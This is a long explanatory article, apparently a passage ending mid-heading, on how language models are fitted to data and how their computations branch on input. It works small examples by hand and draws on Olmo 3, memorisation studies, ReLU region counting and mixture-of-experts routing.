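# How training determines what a large AI model computes, and how far its behaviour can be predicted

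## How a model is fitted to past data

Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents run on large language models. A large language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer compares the function's predictions with existing text, adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the predictions, and repeats this about a million times. Nobody writes the computations that the finished model performs, so people can predict its behaviour only by reasoning from its training or by inspecting and testing it.

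The fitting procedure is the best-understood part of this subject. A few lines of calculus describe it, and small cases can be worked out by hand. A model with two parameters is enough to show what the procedure leaves undetermined.

### What developers write and what training fills in

People design the architecture, a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations with unspecified parameters, and training determines the values of those parameters. People also select the data, a loss that measures how badly the model predicts the data, and an update rule that turns the loss into new parameter values. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) compares the parameters to dials on a very big machine. The dials start at random settings, which produce gibberish, and no human ever sets one deliberately.

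Pietsch (2026) argues in *Words as Difference Makers* that architectural choices, such as the number of layers, carry no assumptions about language itself. This is true of the code, which contains no rules of grammar or facts such as the capital of France. It is not true of the selection of data, because someone has decided how much of it should be science and how much should be fashion.

The Allen Institute for AI has made one project of this kind public in unusual detail. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting family of models, and the institute also released the training text, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training). Newer open releases include the model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.8 billion for each token, and the models of *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Leading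 commercial developers publish far less. Olmo 3 is a good guide to training procedure, but not to what the strongest current models can do.

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Text enters the model as tokens, so "unhappiness" might become "un", "happi" and "ness". The smaller model replaces each token with a list of 4,096 numbers and passes these lists through 32 layers, each of which revises them. Within a layer, a step called attention moves information between tokens. In *The Simple Mathematics of Large Language Models*, Breeden (2026) describes attention as a weighted average whose weights the model computes from the text. In "We walked along the river bank", the list for "bank" should take in a large share of the list for "river". The layer computes a score for each token it might draw on and converts the scores into weights that add up to one, so scores of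 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. A second step, called feed-forward, then transforms each token's list separately.

The parameters are the numbers in the tables that these steps multiply by. In each layer, attention uses four tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, and the feed-forward step uses about twice as many numbers. This comes to about 200 million parameters per layer, or 6.4 billion over 32 layers. Most of the remaining parameters are in the lists for the vocabulary. After the last layer, the model compares the final list with a learned list for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

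Olmo 3's developers trained its models in stages. Pretraining used 5.9 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 5.5 trillion for the larger. The second stage used 100 billion tokens, with a higher share of mathematics, code and questions with answers. The third used long documents, with 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger. All three stages trained the models to predict the next token. The developers then fine-tuned the models on chosen answers and applied reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, and the next-token stages took about 47 of those days. Ettinger and colleagues put the total cost at $2.75 million.

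### One update, worked through

Suppose that in the training text, "mat" follows "The cat sat on the" 60% of the time, "floor" 30% and "chair" 10%, and that the model can predict only these three tokens. The model has one adjustable score per token. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. All three scores start at zero, so each token starts with a probability of one third.

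The loss for one observed token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Averaged over the shares in the data, this is

L = −(0.6 ln q₁ + 0.3 ln q₂ + 0.1 ln q₃),

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the model's probabilities. At one third each, L = ln 3 = 1.099.

Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss with respect to each score, which shows how the loss would change if that score rose a little. For this loss, the slope is the predicted probability minus the share, which gives 0.333 − 0.6 = −0.267 for "mat", +0.033 for "floor" and +0.233 for "chair". The procedure moves each score in the opposite direction to its slope, by the size of the slope times a multiplier that the developers set, called the step size or learning rate. With a step size of 1, the new scores are 0.267, −0.033 and −0.233. The probabilities become about 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, and the loss falls to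 0.993. A second step gives probabilities of 0.49, 0.30 and 0.21 and a loss of 0.947.

The steps shrink as the predictions approach the shares, and they stop when the two agree. The loss is then 0.898, which is the entropy of the shares, or the uncertainty that remains for somebody who knows the proportions exactly. No setting of the scores gives a lower loss on this context, because the context has three different continuations in the data.

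In practice, the target at each position in the text is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all others, so nobody needs to compute the shares. An occurrence of "mat" gives slopes of −0.667, 0.333 and 0.333, and an occurrence of "chair" gives 0.333, 0.333 and −0.667. Averaging the slopes over occurrences in the proportions 6, 3 and 1 gives exactly the slopes above. Minimising this loss means choosing the parameters that make the observed text most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) derives the equivalence in full.

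For a whole corpus, the lowest possible loss is close to zero. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token contexts, while Olmo 3's pretraining data contains roughly 6 × 10¹² tokens. Nearly every long context therefore occurs once, with a single continuation, so a lookup table of the corpus would come close to zero loss. The table would be useless, however, because it would give probability zero to any text outside the corpus. Aboulalaâ distinguishes the distribution of the corpus from the unknown distribution of the language, which many accounts treat as the same. Training lowers the loss on the corpus, but this doesn't guarantee a low loss on the language, which is the actual goal.

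### From three scores to billions of parameters

Three things make the same calculation feasible at scale.

The computer cannot work through trillions of tokens before every update, so it uses the average slopes over a batch, a random sample that is small relative to the corpus. The batch's gradient (the full list of slopes, one per parameter) varies from batch to batch, but on average it equals the gradient for the entire corpus. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, a batch was 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, and the pretraining run took about 1.4 million updates.

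Backpropagation calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. For example, a simple model might multiply its input by one parameter and then multiply the result by a second. If the input is 2 and the parameters are 0.5 and 3, the intermediate value is 1 and the output is 3. If the right answer is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 0.5 and its slope with respect to the output is 1. The remaining slopes are calculated backwards from there. The slope for the second parameter is the output slope times the intermediate value, or 1 × 1 = 1. The slope for the intermediate value is the output slope times the second parameter, or 1 × 3 = 3. Multiplying that by the input gives the slope for the first parameter, 3 × 2 = 6. Because the calculations for earlier parameters reuse the results from later ones, one forward and one backward pass through a 32-layer network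 give billions of slopes, without a separate experiment for each parameter.

Plain gradient descent determines how far each parameter moves by multiplying its slope by the same learning rate, although slopes in a large network differ by orders of magnitude. Adam, which most language-model projects use in some version, keeps a running average of each parameter's recent slopes and another of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, then multiplies the result by the learning rate. If one parameter has a steady slope of 1 and another a steady slope of 0.001, plain gradient descent moves the first a thousand times as far, while Adam moves both by about the learning rate, which peaked at 0.0003 for the smaller Olmo 3 model. Adam barely moves a parameter whose slope keeps changing sign, because the running average of its slopes stays near zero.

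Ettinger and colleagues report these settings for pretraining. The number of updates and the ratio of tokens to parameters can be calculated from them by division.

| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 64 |
| Numbers per token inside the model | 4,096 | 5,120 |
| Pretraining tokens | 5.93 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
| Tokens per batch | 4.2 million | 8.4 million |
| Updates | about 1.4 million | about 660,000 |
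| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| Tokens per parameter | about 850 | about 170 |

### Why shared parameters decide unseen cases

In the three-token example, the context had its own set of scores. A real model cannot store a separate set for each of 10⁴⁷ contexts, so it uses the same parameters for all of them. This sharing makes a model useful. Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists of numbers, so an update on a sentence about a cat also changes the prediction for a similar sentence about a dog. An update on one context also changes the predictions for contexts that the data never contained, in ways that the data do not fully determine.

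A model with two features and two weights is enough to show this. Context A has both features, written (1,1), and context B has only the first, written (1,0). The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to get s, and converts s into a probability that the answer is 1, using the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The training data include A, always with answer 1, but do not include B.

Both weights start at zero, so A's sum is 0 and its probability is 0.5. The slope for each weight is (prediction minus target) times the feature, which is −0.5 for both. One step of size 1 changes the weights to (0.5, 0.5). A's sum is now 1 and its probability is 0.73. B's sum is now 0.5 and its probability has risen to 0.62, although the training data included no examples of B.

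If the weights start at −1 and 1 instead, A's sum is again 0, its probability is again 0.5, and the slopes are the same. The step changes the weights to −0.5 and 1.5. A's probability is then 0.73, as before, but B's sum is −0.5 and its probability is 0.38. The two models have the same loss on this data, and would on any more data of the same kind, but they give opposite answers for B.

The models disagree about B because training on A constrains only the sum of the two weights. Every example of A raises both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at 0 in one run and −2 in the other. With more training on A, both models favour answer 1 for B once A's probability passes 0.88, although their sums for B still differ by 1. With starting weights of −3 and 3, they would not agree until A's probability exceeded 0.997. A few examples of B would remove the ambiguity far more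 directly.

A seemingly routine change in the update rule can also determine the answer for B, a case that nobody tested. Many projects use weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a small fraction at every step. Adding it to this example gradually removes the difference between the weights, so both runs approach the same answer for B even though the data hasn't changed.

A model with billions of parameters has far more room of this kind, but also far more data to limit it. Experiments are needed to find out how much room is left in practice, and how far training runs with different random starting values diverge. The example shows that neither can be determined from a low loss alone.

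### Why the model cannot simply store its data

Current models have far too little capacity to store their whole training corpus, so they cannot avoid this by memorising it.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise. By their definition, a model has memorised a text to the extent that the text can be encoded in fewer bits with the model than without it. On ordinary text, this measure mixes memory with general skill, because a model that can add will compress sums it never saw. So they used random strings, which have no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. They trained small models on larger and larger sets of strings until the total number of memorised bits stopped rising.

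The amount memorised stopped growing at a level roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for instance, reached about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. The paper's main estimate is 3.6 bits per parameter. Across the 16 model shapes, the average was 3.51 when each parameter used 16 bits and 3.83 when each used 32, so doubling the precision increased memorisation only slightly. Individual shapes in the 16-bit runs ranged from about 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter.

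The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter depends on the experimental setup, and other measurements differ. Earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li on invented biographies, which *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites alongside the 3.6 figure, found about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gets about 0.78 with the same kind of random-data test on another family of small models. The result also depends on how often the model sees each fact in training. In the biography experiments, 1,000 exposures gave 2 bits per parameter and 100 gave only 1.

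Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier studies understated capacity because their models were trained too briefly and with too little tuning. Their own one-layer models had to recall every one of up to 49,920 random facts, with up to 40,000 exposures per fact and an extensive search for good training settings. The width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so capacity grew exponentially with width. This result counts only the layers and leaves out the table of token lists, which in these experiments grew along with the facts. A large corpus also offers far fewer than 40,000 exposures per fact. Olmo 3's developers cap the repetition of even their best web text at seven.

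The question about storage can be answered without resolving any of this, because a parameter that occupies 16 bits cannot hold more than 16 bits of information, however the model is trained. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, so it can hold at most 0.09 bits per token, or 0.02 at the measured capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. The toy context with three possible continuations needs 1.3 bits per token (its entropy of 0.898, converted from natural logarithms to bits). At that rate, the measured capacity would cover fewer than two tokens in a hundred. Repeated documents in the training mix reduce the amount of distinct text by at most a factor of seven, which would still leave the model too little capacity to store all of it at that rate.

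Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with web text and found that models stored individual passages until they ran out of capacity. Once the data exceeded that capacity, storage of particular passages declined, and the loss on text outside the training set began to fall. One explanation they mention is that a model that can no longer keep examples apart must share information between them, and that generalisation consists of this sharing. The explanation fits their curves, but they offer it as a theory.

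### What stays word for word

A model's average capacity is a poor guide to how much of a particular text it has memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly, repeating this every ten characters through the book. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because reaching it requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

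Meta's model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Passages that the model had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book and 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. The model could reproduce the *Harry Potter* book almost in full when given only its opening words.

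The controls make this result convincing. The same test on four books published in 2025, after the model was trained, found only copyright notices and popular quotations. For one of these novels, no passage of its own text came within ten orders of magnitude of the threshold. Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could complete a passage from the King James Bible and a line from a Barack Obama speech that were quoted in one of the test books, presumably because both appear on many websites.

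Repetition is the most likely explanation of the pattern, and it is consistent with the capacity measurements. Morris and colleagues removed every duplicate from their web text, and with enough data their models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. Popular books appear in training data many times, as copies and quotations. How well a model memorises a passage seems to depend on the passage's frequency relative to the rest of the corpus. *Hubble* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which models of 1 and 8 billion parameters were trained on corpora of 100 and 500 billion tokens with chosen passages inserted. The models memorised the same passages less well when the corpus was larger, an effect the project calls dilution.

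*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that four commercial chatbots also produced long near-verbatim passages. Longer matches are stronger evidence of memorisation, because a capable model can produce a short phrase such as "two cups on the table" without having memorised it. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) disputes a widely noticed claim that models can reproduce 85 to 90% of certain books after fine-tuning. That figure counts five-word matches across a hundred attempts per excerpt, using prompts that summarise the excerpt. The usual standard is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, and Cooper accepts that the study behind the claim did extract some long passages by that standard.

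For the small amount of text that is repeated often in the training data, one can predict a model's output by looking up the text. Predicting its output in all other cases requires knowing what the shared parameters do.

### The main choices and how they go wrong

Developers have the most control over what the parameters encode when they choose the mix of training data. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is 76% web pages, 14% academic documents, 7% program code and 3% mathematical web pages, plus small amounts of research papers and encyclopedia text. To find the proportions, the team trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mix, scored them on a set of tasks and fitted a formula that predicts the score from the mix. The chosen mix had a far larger share of science and software than the web does. In a test with models of 1 billion parameters, it improved the average result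 but gave slightly worse results on 13 of 54 tasks.

This method chooses the mix by measurement rather than taste, and it takes little compute compared with a full run. But the choice depends on the tasks in the battery. When the team used batteries that stressed question answering, mathematics or coding, they got different mixes, each better on the battery used to choose it.

Training data also limit how recent a model's information can be, and they usually have no single cut-off date. Olmo 3's web pages run to the end of December 2024 and its academic documents to the same month. The mathematical web pages stop in September 2024, the research papers in April 2023 and Wikipedia in March 2023. Because the Wikipedia data end before mid-2023, the model's answer to a question about an event from that time will depend on what web pages said about it. For events after December 2024, the pretraining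 data contain only what people had announced or guessed beforehand.

With a fixed amount of training computation, developers must trade model size against the amount of data. A widely used rule from a 2022 study nicknamed Chinchilla recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. Olmo 3 goes far past that, to about 170 tokens per parameter in the large model and 850 in the small one. A smaller model trained for longer costs less each time somebody runs it, which matters because a model is trained once and used constantly. A model with more parameters reaches a lower loss from the same text and has more room for rare facts, but it also memorises more passages. Developers choose the balance partly with scaling formulas, which forecast the loss from model size and the amount of data.

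A badly chosen step size causes the most visible failures. A step that is too small wastes computation, and one that is too large overshoots. In the three-token example, a step of size 10 from the same start moves the probabilities in the right direction but too far, raising "mat" to 0.95 and lowering "chair" to below 0.01. The loss rises from 1.099 to 1.455 because the model now gives almost all the probability to a token that is correct only 60% of the time. In a large run, overshooting shows up as a loss spike, a sudden jump in a curve that had been falling for weeks. Some runs recover by themselves, but in others the developers have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

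Several precautions in Olmo 3 guard against this. The learning rate climbs from zero over the first 2,000 updates, then declines to about a tenth of its peak. If the overall length of the gradient exceeds 1, the program scales it down to 1. The program also rescales the numbers that go into attention, which, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), keeps the attention scores from growing too large. A checkpoint saved while the learning rate is high performs worse than it would after the rate had fallen, which makes a run in progress harder to judge. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team therefore judged progress by averaging the parameters of four checkpoints, 1,000 updates apart.

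Duplicated data produce no such warning sign. The training loss is lower because the model can recite repeated passages, and the damage appears only in tests for memorised passages or on fresh text. Duplication is common on the web. Of the 38.7 billion web documents that survived the first filters for Olmo 3, 67% were exact copies of others, and 9.7 billion remained after the team also removed near-copies and repeated boilerplate. The team then deliberately repeated the best 5% of documents several times, which worked better than filling the same space with mediocre ones, at least up to the cap of seven.

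Test questions in the training data are even harder to notice, because they raise the model's score, which then no longer measures how well the model handles questions it hasn't seen. Comparing the model's scores on a suspect test and on new questions of the same kind exposes the problem. So does searching the training text, but outsiders can do that only if the developers publish it. Olmo 3's team built a tool to remove test questions from the model's second-stage data, and the tool was ready for the last of five trial rounds.

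Training data can still resemble a test after the test's questions have been removed. For each of the 7,500 training problems that come with MATH, a standard test of competition mathematics, the team generated 100 similar problems with solutions. In a trial run, this material raised the MATH score by 13 points. This is allowed, but it makes MATH a poorer guide to mathematical ability in general. Ettinger and colleagues evidently worried about such effects, because they set aside four tests that nobody ran on the model before its release. On the mathematics tests used during development, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61.9, just behind the 64.7 of Qwen 2.5 32B, a Chinese model of the same size. On the reserved mathematics test, it scored 29.6 against Qwen's 40.7. The wider gap is what one would expect if the team had chosen data to suit the tests used in development, but it does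 not prove this, because the reserved test has a different kind of question.

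## How a trained model branches on its input

After training, a model's parameters stay fixed, but the calculations that use them still depend on the input text. Parts of the model switch on for one prompt and off for another, so two prompts can follow different paths through the same network. Knowing how many paths there are and how much they differ would help predict the model's behaviour from its parameters. One can work out both by hand for a very small network of the simplest kind.

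### Units that switch on and off

The feed-forward step in each layer of a language model contains thousands of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed function. The simplest common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is on when its sum, including the constant, is positive and off otherwise.

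The activation pattern for an input is the record of which units are on. A unit that is off contributes nothing, and a unit that is on passes its sum along unchanged. For a given pattern, the network therefore only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its output is a weighted sum of the original inputs plus a constant. The network applies the same linear formula to all inputs that share a pattern, and usually a different formula to inputs with another pattern.

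The inputs that share a pattern form a region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that these regions are convex, so if two inputs have the same pattern, every input on the straight line between them has it too. At the border between two regions, some unit's sum passes through zero. The formulas on both sides give the same output there, so the output's slope changes at the border but its value doesn't jump.

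### The tent function

Two units are enough to make a useful example:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), for inputs x from 0 to 1.

The ramp unit, ReLU(x), is on for every input above 0, and the bend unit, ReLU(x − 0.5), is on for every input above 0.5. Below 0.5 the formula is 2x, and above 0.5 it is 2x − 4(x − 0.5), which simplifies to 2 − 2x. The graph is tent-shaped, rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0.

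A deeper network can feed the output of one tent into another. With two tents there are four straight pieces, one for each pattern of the two bend units:

| Input | Bend unit in tent 1 | Bend unit in tent 2 | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | off | off | 4x |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | off | on | 2 − 4x |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | on | on | 4x − 2 |
| 0.75 to 1 | on | off | 4 − 4x |

Each additional tent doubles the number of pieces and their steepness. Ten tents use 20 units and produce 1,024 pieces, each with a slope of 1,024 or −1,024. In a network with all its units in a single layer, each unit adds at most one bend, so the network would need at least 1,023 units to produce the same graph.

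The ten-tent network turns an input of 0.2 into 0.8 and an input of 0.2001 into 0.9024, multiplying the difference of 0.0001 by 1,024. An input of 0.201 gives 0.176, and its activation pattern differs from that of 0.2 only in the bend unit of the tenth tent. Knowing the input to two decimal places doesn't narrow down the output, because a range of 0.01 covers about ten pieces, and the output takes every value from 0 to 1 on each piece.

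### How many patterns typical networks have

The tents show that the number of patterns can grow exponentially with depth, and it can grow even faster with more inputs. Su and Liu (2026), in *Expressivity of Transformers*, give the example of a network with two inputs and two layers of three units each. Three lines can divide a plane into at most 7 regions, and if the next layer divides each of these into 7, the total is 49. By the same rule, one layer of 32 units can make at most 529 regions from two inputs, and three such layers can make at most 529³, or about 148 million.

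Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions that networks of this size actually have. Their theory predicts a typical count of about nᵈ/d!, where n is the total number of units and d the number of inputs. For 96 units and two inputs this gives 4,608, however the units are arranged in layers. Networks with random starting values did have about that many. Hanin and Rolnick then trained the networks to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task for which extra regions would help. Across 40 training runs the count rose, generally more when there was more to memorise, but it stayed within a small multiple of its starting value. On images of handwritten digits, counts in flat slices of the input space dipped slightly early in training and then recovered.

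They argue that many regions can arise only if typical units switch on and off repeatedly as the input changes, which requires either very steep slopes or precise coordination between layers. The tents have this coordination because their designer placed every bend exactly halfway up the previous tent's output. Random starting values don't provide it, and gradient descent seems to have trouble producing it.

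This is good evidence that depth adds little to the typical count, but it comes from small networks. "Few" patterns may also be far more than anyone could list when a network takes thousands of numbers as input, because the number of inputs is the exponent in the formula. When the inputs outnumber the units, as with the 784 pixels of a digit image and 96 units, the theorem's upper limit is 2⁹⁶, which counts every combination of units being on or off.

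There is also no practical way to count a network's linear regions exactly in general. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that exact counting is #P-hard even with one layer of units. Unless a widely believed conjecture is false, the worst-case running time of any exact method therefore grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. With two or more layers, it is hard even to decide whether a network has more than one region, or to estimate the count to within an exponential factor. These are worst-case results, and the regions of networks trained by gradient descent may be easier to count. Stargalla and colleagues also found six definitions of a region in earlier work. For one small network in their paper, the count ranges from 3 to 8 depending on the definition, so figures from different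 papers are often not comparable.

### Is a network a decision tree?

A decision tree is a set of yes/no questions in which each answer determines the next question and the last answer leads to a result. People often prefer decision trees to neural networks because they can read small trees. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows that every ReLU network is equivalent to a decision tree that gives exactly the same outputs. Each question is whether a particular unit's sum is positive, starting with the first layer and continuing layer by layer, and the result is the linear formula for that pattern of answers. Aytekin presents the tree as a way to address the black-box nature of neural networks.

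Writing a network as a decision tree works well for tiny networks, where it allows the kind of prediction that people would like to make about large models. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute x² from examples between −2.5 and 2.5. The units used a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. The tree has 16 end points, but most of them can't be reached because they require contradictory answers, such as an input both below −1.16 and above 0.32. That leaves five formulas. For inputs above 1 the formula is 3.47x − 2.83, so for an input of 10, far outside the training data, the network will return 31.9 instead of 100. The formulas also show that the network never learned that x and −x have the same square, because it returns 0.64 for 1 and 0.88 for −1.

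The tree is equivalent to the network, but it doesn't make a large network easier to understand, partly because of its size. Each unit can double the number of branches, so a first layer of 64 units already gives up to 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Aytekin calls this intractable and hopes that removing contradictory and unused branches will help. Removal isn't always enough. In the ten-tent example, all 1,024 formulas are in use, and a reader who went through every one would understand the network less well than a reader who knew that it applies a tent ten times. In a large model, each question would also be whether a weighted sum of thousands of numbers is above zero, and there is no reason to expect such a sum to mean anything to a person.

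For any one input, a researcher can run a ReLU network, record which units are active and compute the exact formula the network applied. The formula shows how the output responds to small changes in the input, as long as no unit switches on or off.

Aytekin's proof covers several older kinds of network but not attention. Attention multiplies together numbers that are each computed from the text, so no linear formula gives its result, even when the state of every unit is fixed.

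### Smooth gates

Current language models also generally use smooth functions where the simple theory has ReLU. One example is Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) introduced in July as the first open model in the three-trillion-parameter class. Each of its units computes two weighted sums, a gate g and a value u. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper about running the model efficiently, gives the output as

[4 tanh(g/4) · σ(g)] × [25 tanh(u/25)].

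Here σ(g) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), which rises from 0 to 1, and tanh is a similar curve that rises from −1 to 1. With u at 1, a gate of −6 gives an output of −0.01, a gate of −1 gives −0.26, a gate of 1 gives 0.72 and a gate of 6 gives 3.6. The output changes smoothly with the gate. A unit with a strongly negative gate is off for practical purposes, and one with a gate near zero is partly on.

In a network with smooth activation functions, branching is a matter of degree. Aytekin extends the tree to these functions by treating them as having infinitely many straight pieces, which makes the tree infinitely wide, and concedes that this may not be useful. A tree with a separate branch for every possible value only tabulates the network's outputs. Researchers can still record an activation pattern for a smooth network by choosing a threshold above which a unit counts as on. Whether the pattern is informative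 depends on how the trained model uses its units.

### Yes/no routing in GPT-2 Small

Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, looked for switch-like behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 3,072 smooth units. Balogh ran the model on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and counted a unit as on when its output exceeded 0.1.

In the last layer of GPT-2, seven units were on for most tokens, while unit 2123 was on for only 11%. Unit 2123 was on for 0.5% of tokens when all seven were on, and for 94.7% when none of them were. Balogh compared this with 1,000 random choices of seven frequently active units and one rarely active unit, and none showed as strong a relationship. An untrained copy of GPT-2 showed no relationship, so training must have produced it.

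To test whether the pattern mattered, Balogh deleted the layer's entire feed-forward output and measured the change in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and is higher when predictions are worse. Perplexity rose by 43.3%, from 5.4 to 7.7, for tokens where none of the seven units was on, and by 10.1%, from 39.5 to 43.5, where all seven were on. The on/off state of a few units thus indicates how much the whole layer contributes to a prediction. But those units may not control how much it contributes. Setting unit 2123 alone to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so Balogh calls the unit diagnostic, not causal.

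Balogh also used eight units, mostly different ones, to predict which tokens were in the quarter that needed the most nonlinear processing. On/off states gave 79.2% accuracy and exact values gave 78.8%, both only slightly better than the 75% from always answering "no". The similar scores are therefore weak evidence for Balogh's conclusion that the routing decision is essentially binary. Exact values were clearly better at predicting the size of the layer's output, explaining 36% of the variation, against 22% for on/off states.

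The pattern is also confined to part of one small model. Balogh found nothing like it in the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, and the clean version did not reappear in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large. One explanation Balogh offers is that a small network needs sharp switches because it lacks the capacity for anything smoother. If so, we can infer little from the finding about Kimi K3, which has more than 20,000 times as many parameters, and studies that trace whole circuits are a better guide to large models.

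### What attention reads

Attention computes its weights from the text, so the prompt determines how much each earlier token contributes to a given position. The weights never reach exactly zero, but when one token's score is far above the rest, attention in effect selects that token. With two tokens, a gap of 5 between their scores gives the higher-scoring one a weight of 0.993, and a gap of 10 gives it 0.99995.

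Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks*, use this resemblance to extend the theory of regions to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They prove that a transformer can approximate functions whose number of linear pieces grows exponentially with depth. Su and Liu find that, in an idealised transformer whose attention always selects a single token, the maximum number of regions grows as N to the power d × L, where N is the number of tokens, d the number of values per token and L the number of layers. With four tokens and two values per token, this gives 16 regions for one layer, 256 for two and 4,096 for three. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, with 8,192 tokens, 4,096 values per token and 32 layers, it gives a number with about 513,000 digits.

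Both results describe what the best possible choice of parameters could achieve. Hanin and Rolnick's experiments are a reason not to assume that trained networks reach these maximums. Real attention is smooth, so it has no exact regions, although Su and Liu prove that it stays close to the idealised version when the weights are sharp enough.

Some recent models make an all-or-nothing choice within attention. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *DeepSeek V4*, some layers of DeepSeek-V4 score the available positions and attend only to a fixed number with the highest scores. A position that scores just below the cutoff contributes nothing through this selection.

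### Which experts run

Most of the largest open models divide the feed-forward step into many smaller networks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. Su, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*. A router multiplies the token's list of numbers by a table of parameters to get one score per expert. The layer runs the k experts with the highest scores, converts those scores into weights that sum to one, multiplies each expert's output by its weight, and adds the results.

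Suppose a layer runs the two highest-scoring of four experts, and experts A, B, C and D score 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0. It runs A with a weight of 0.73 and B with a weight of 0.27. If a slightly different wording raises C's score to 1.1, the layer runs C in place of B, with a weight of 0.29. The output can therefore jump, which never happens at the border between two regions of a ReLU network.

The number of possible sets of experts has grown quickly. *MoRE* (2026) lists the settings of two earlier models, Mixtral 8x22B and Kimi K2. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model that runs 8 of 256 experts, which allows about 4.1 × 10¹⁴ sets in each layer. Kimi K3 runs 16 of 896 experts.

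| Model | Year | Experts per layer | Run per token | Possible sets per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 2024 | 8 | 2 | 28 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 384 | 8 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 256 | 8 | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 384 | 6 | 4.3 × 10¹² |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 896 | 16 | 7.2 × 10³³ |

The three 2026 models also have one or two shared experts per layer that run for every token. According to Kimi's model card, K3 has 93 layers, all but one with experts, so the number of possible paths for a single token has more than 3,000 digits. Each token uses about 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters.

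Developers influence which of these sets occur. In Kimi K3, according to *GC-MoE K3*, the layer adds a separate correction to each expert's score when it selects the top 16, but not when it computes the weights. Such corrections are usually meant to spread the work evenly, and they can send a token to an expert that its score alone would not have selected. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the previous DeepSeek model limited how many machines could hold the experts for one token, which ruled out many combinations. The new model drops that limit.

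The same report describes a fixed rule that assigns experts in the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4 based only on the token's identity. Anyone with the rule can look up which experts will run in those layers without running the model. The web page *DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts the number of these layers at three.

In a design called Expert Choice, each expert chooses a fixed number of tokens from the batch, instead of each token choosing its experts. The path of one token therefore depends on the other tokens in the batch. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this design fits poorly with generating text one token at a time and has not replaced the usual procedure in language models.

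### How each token changes the rest

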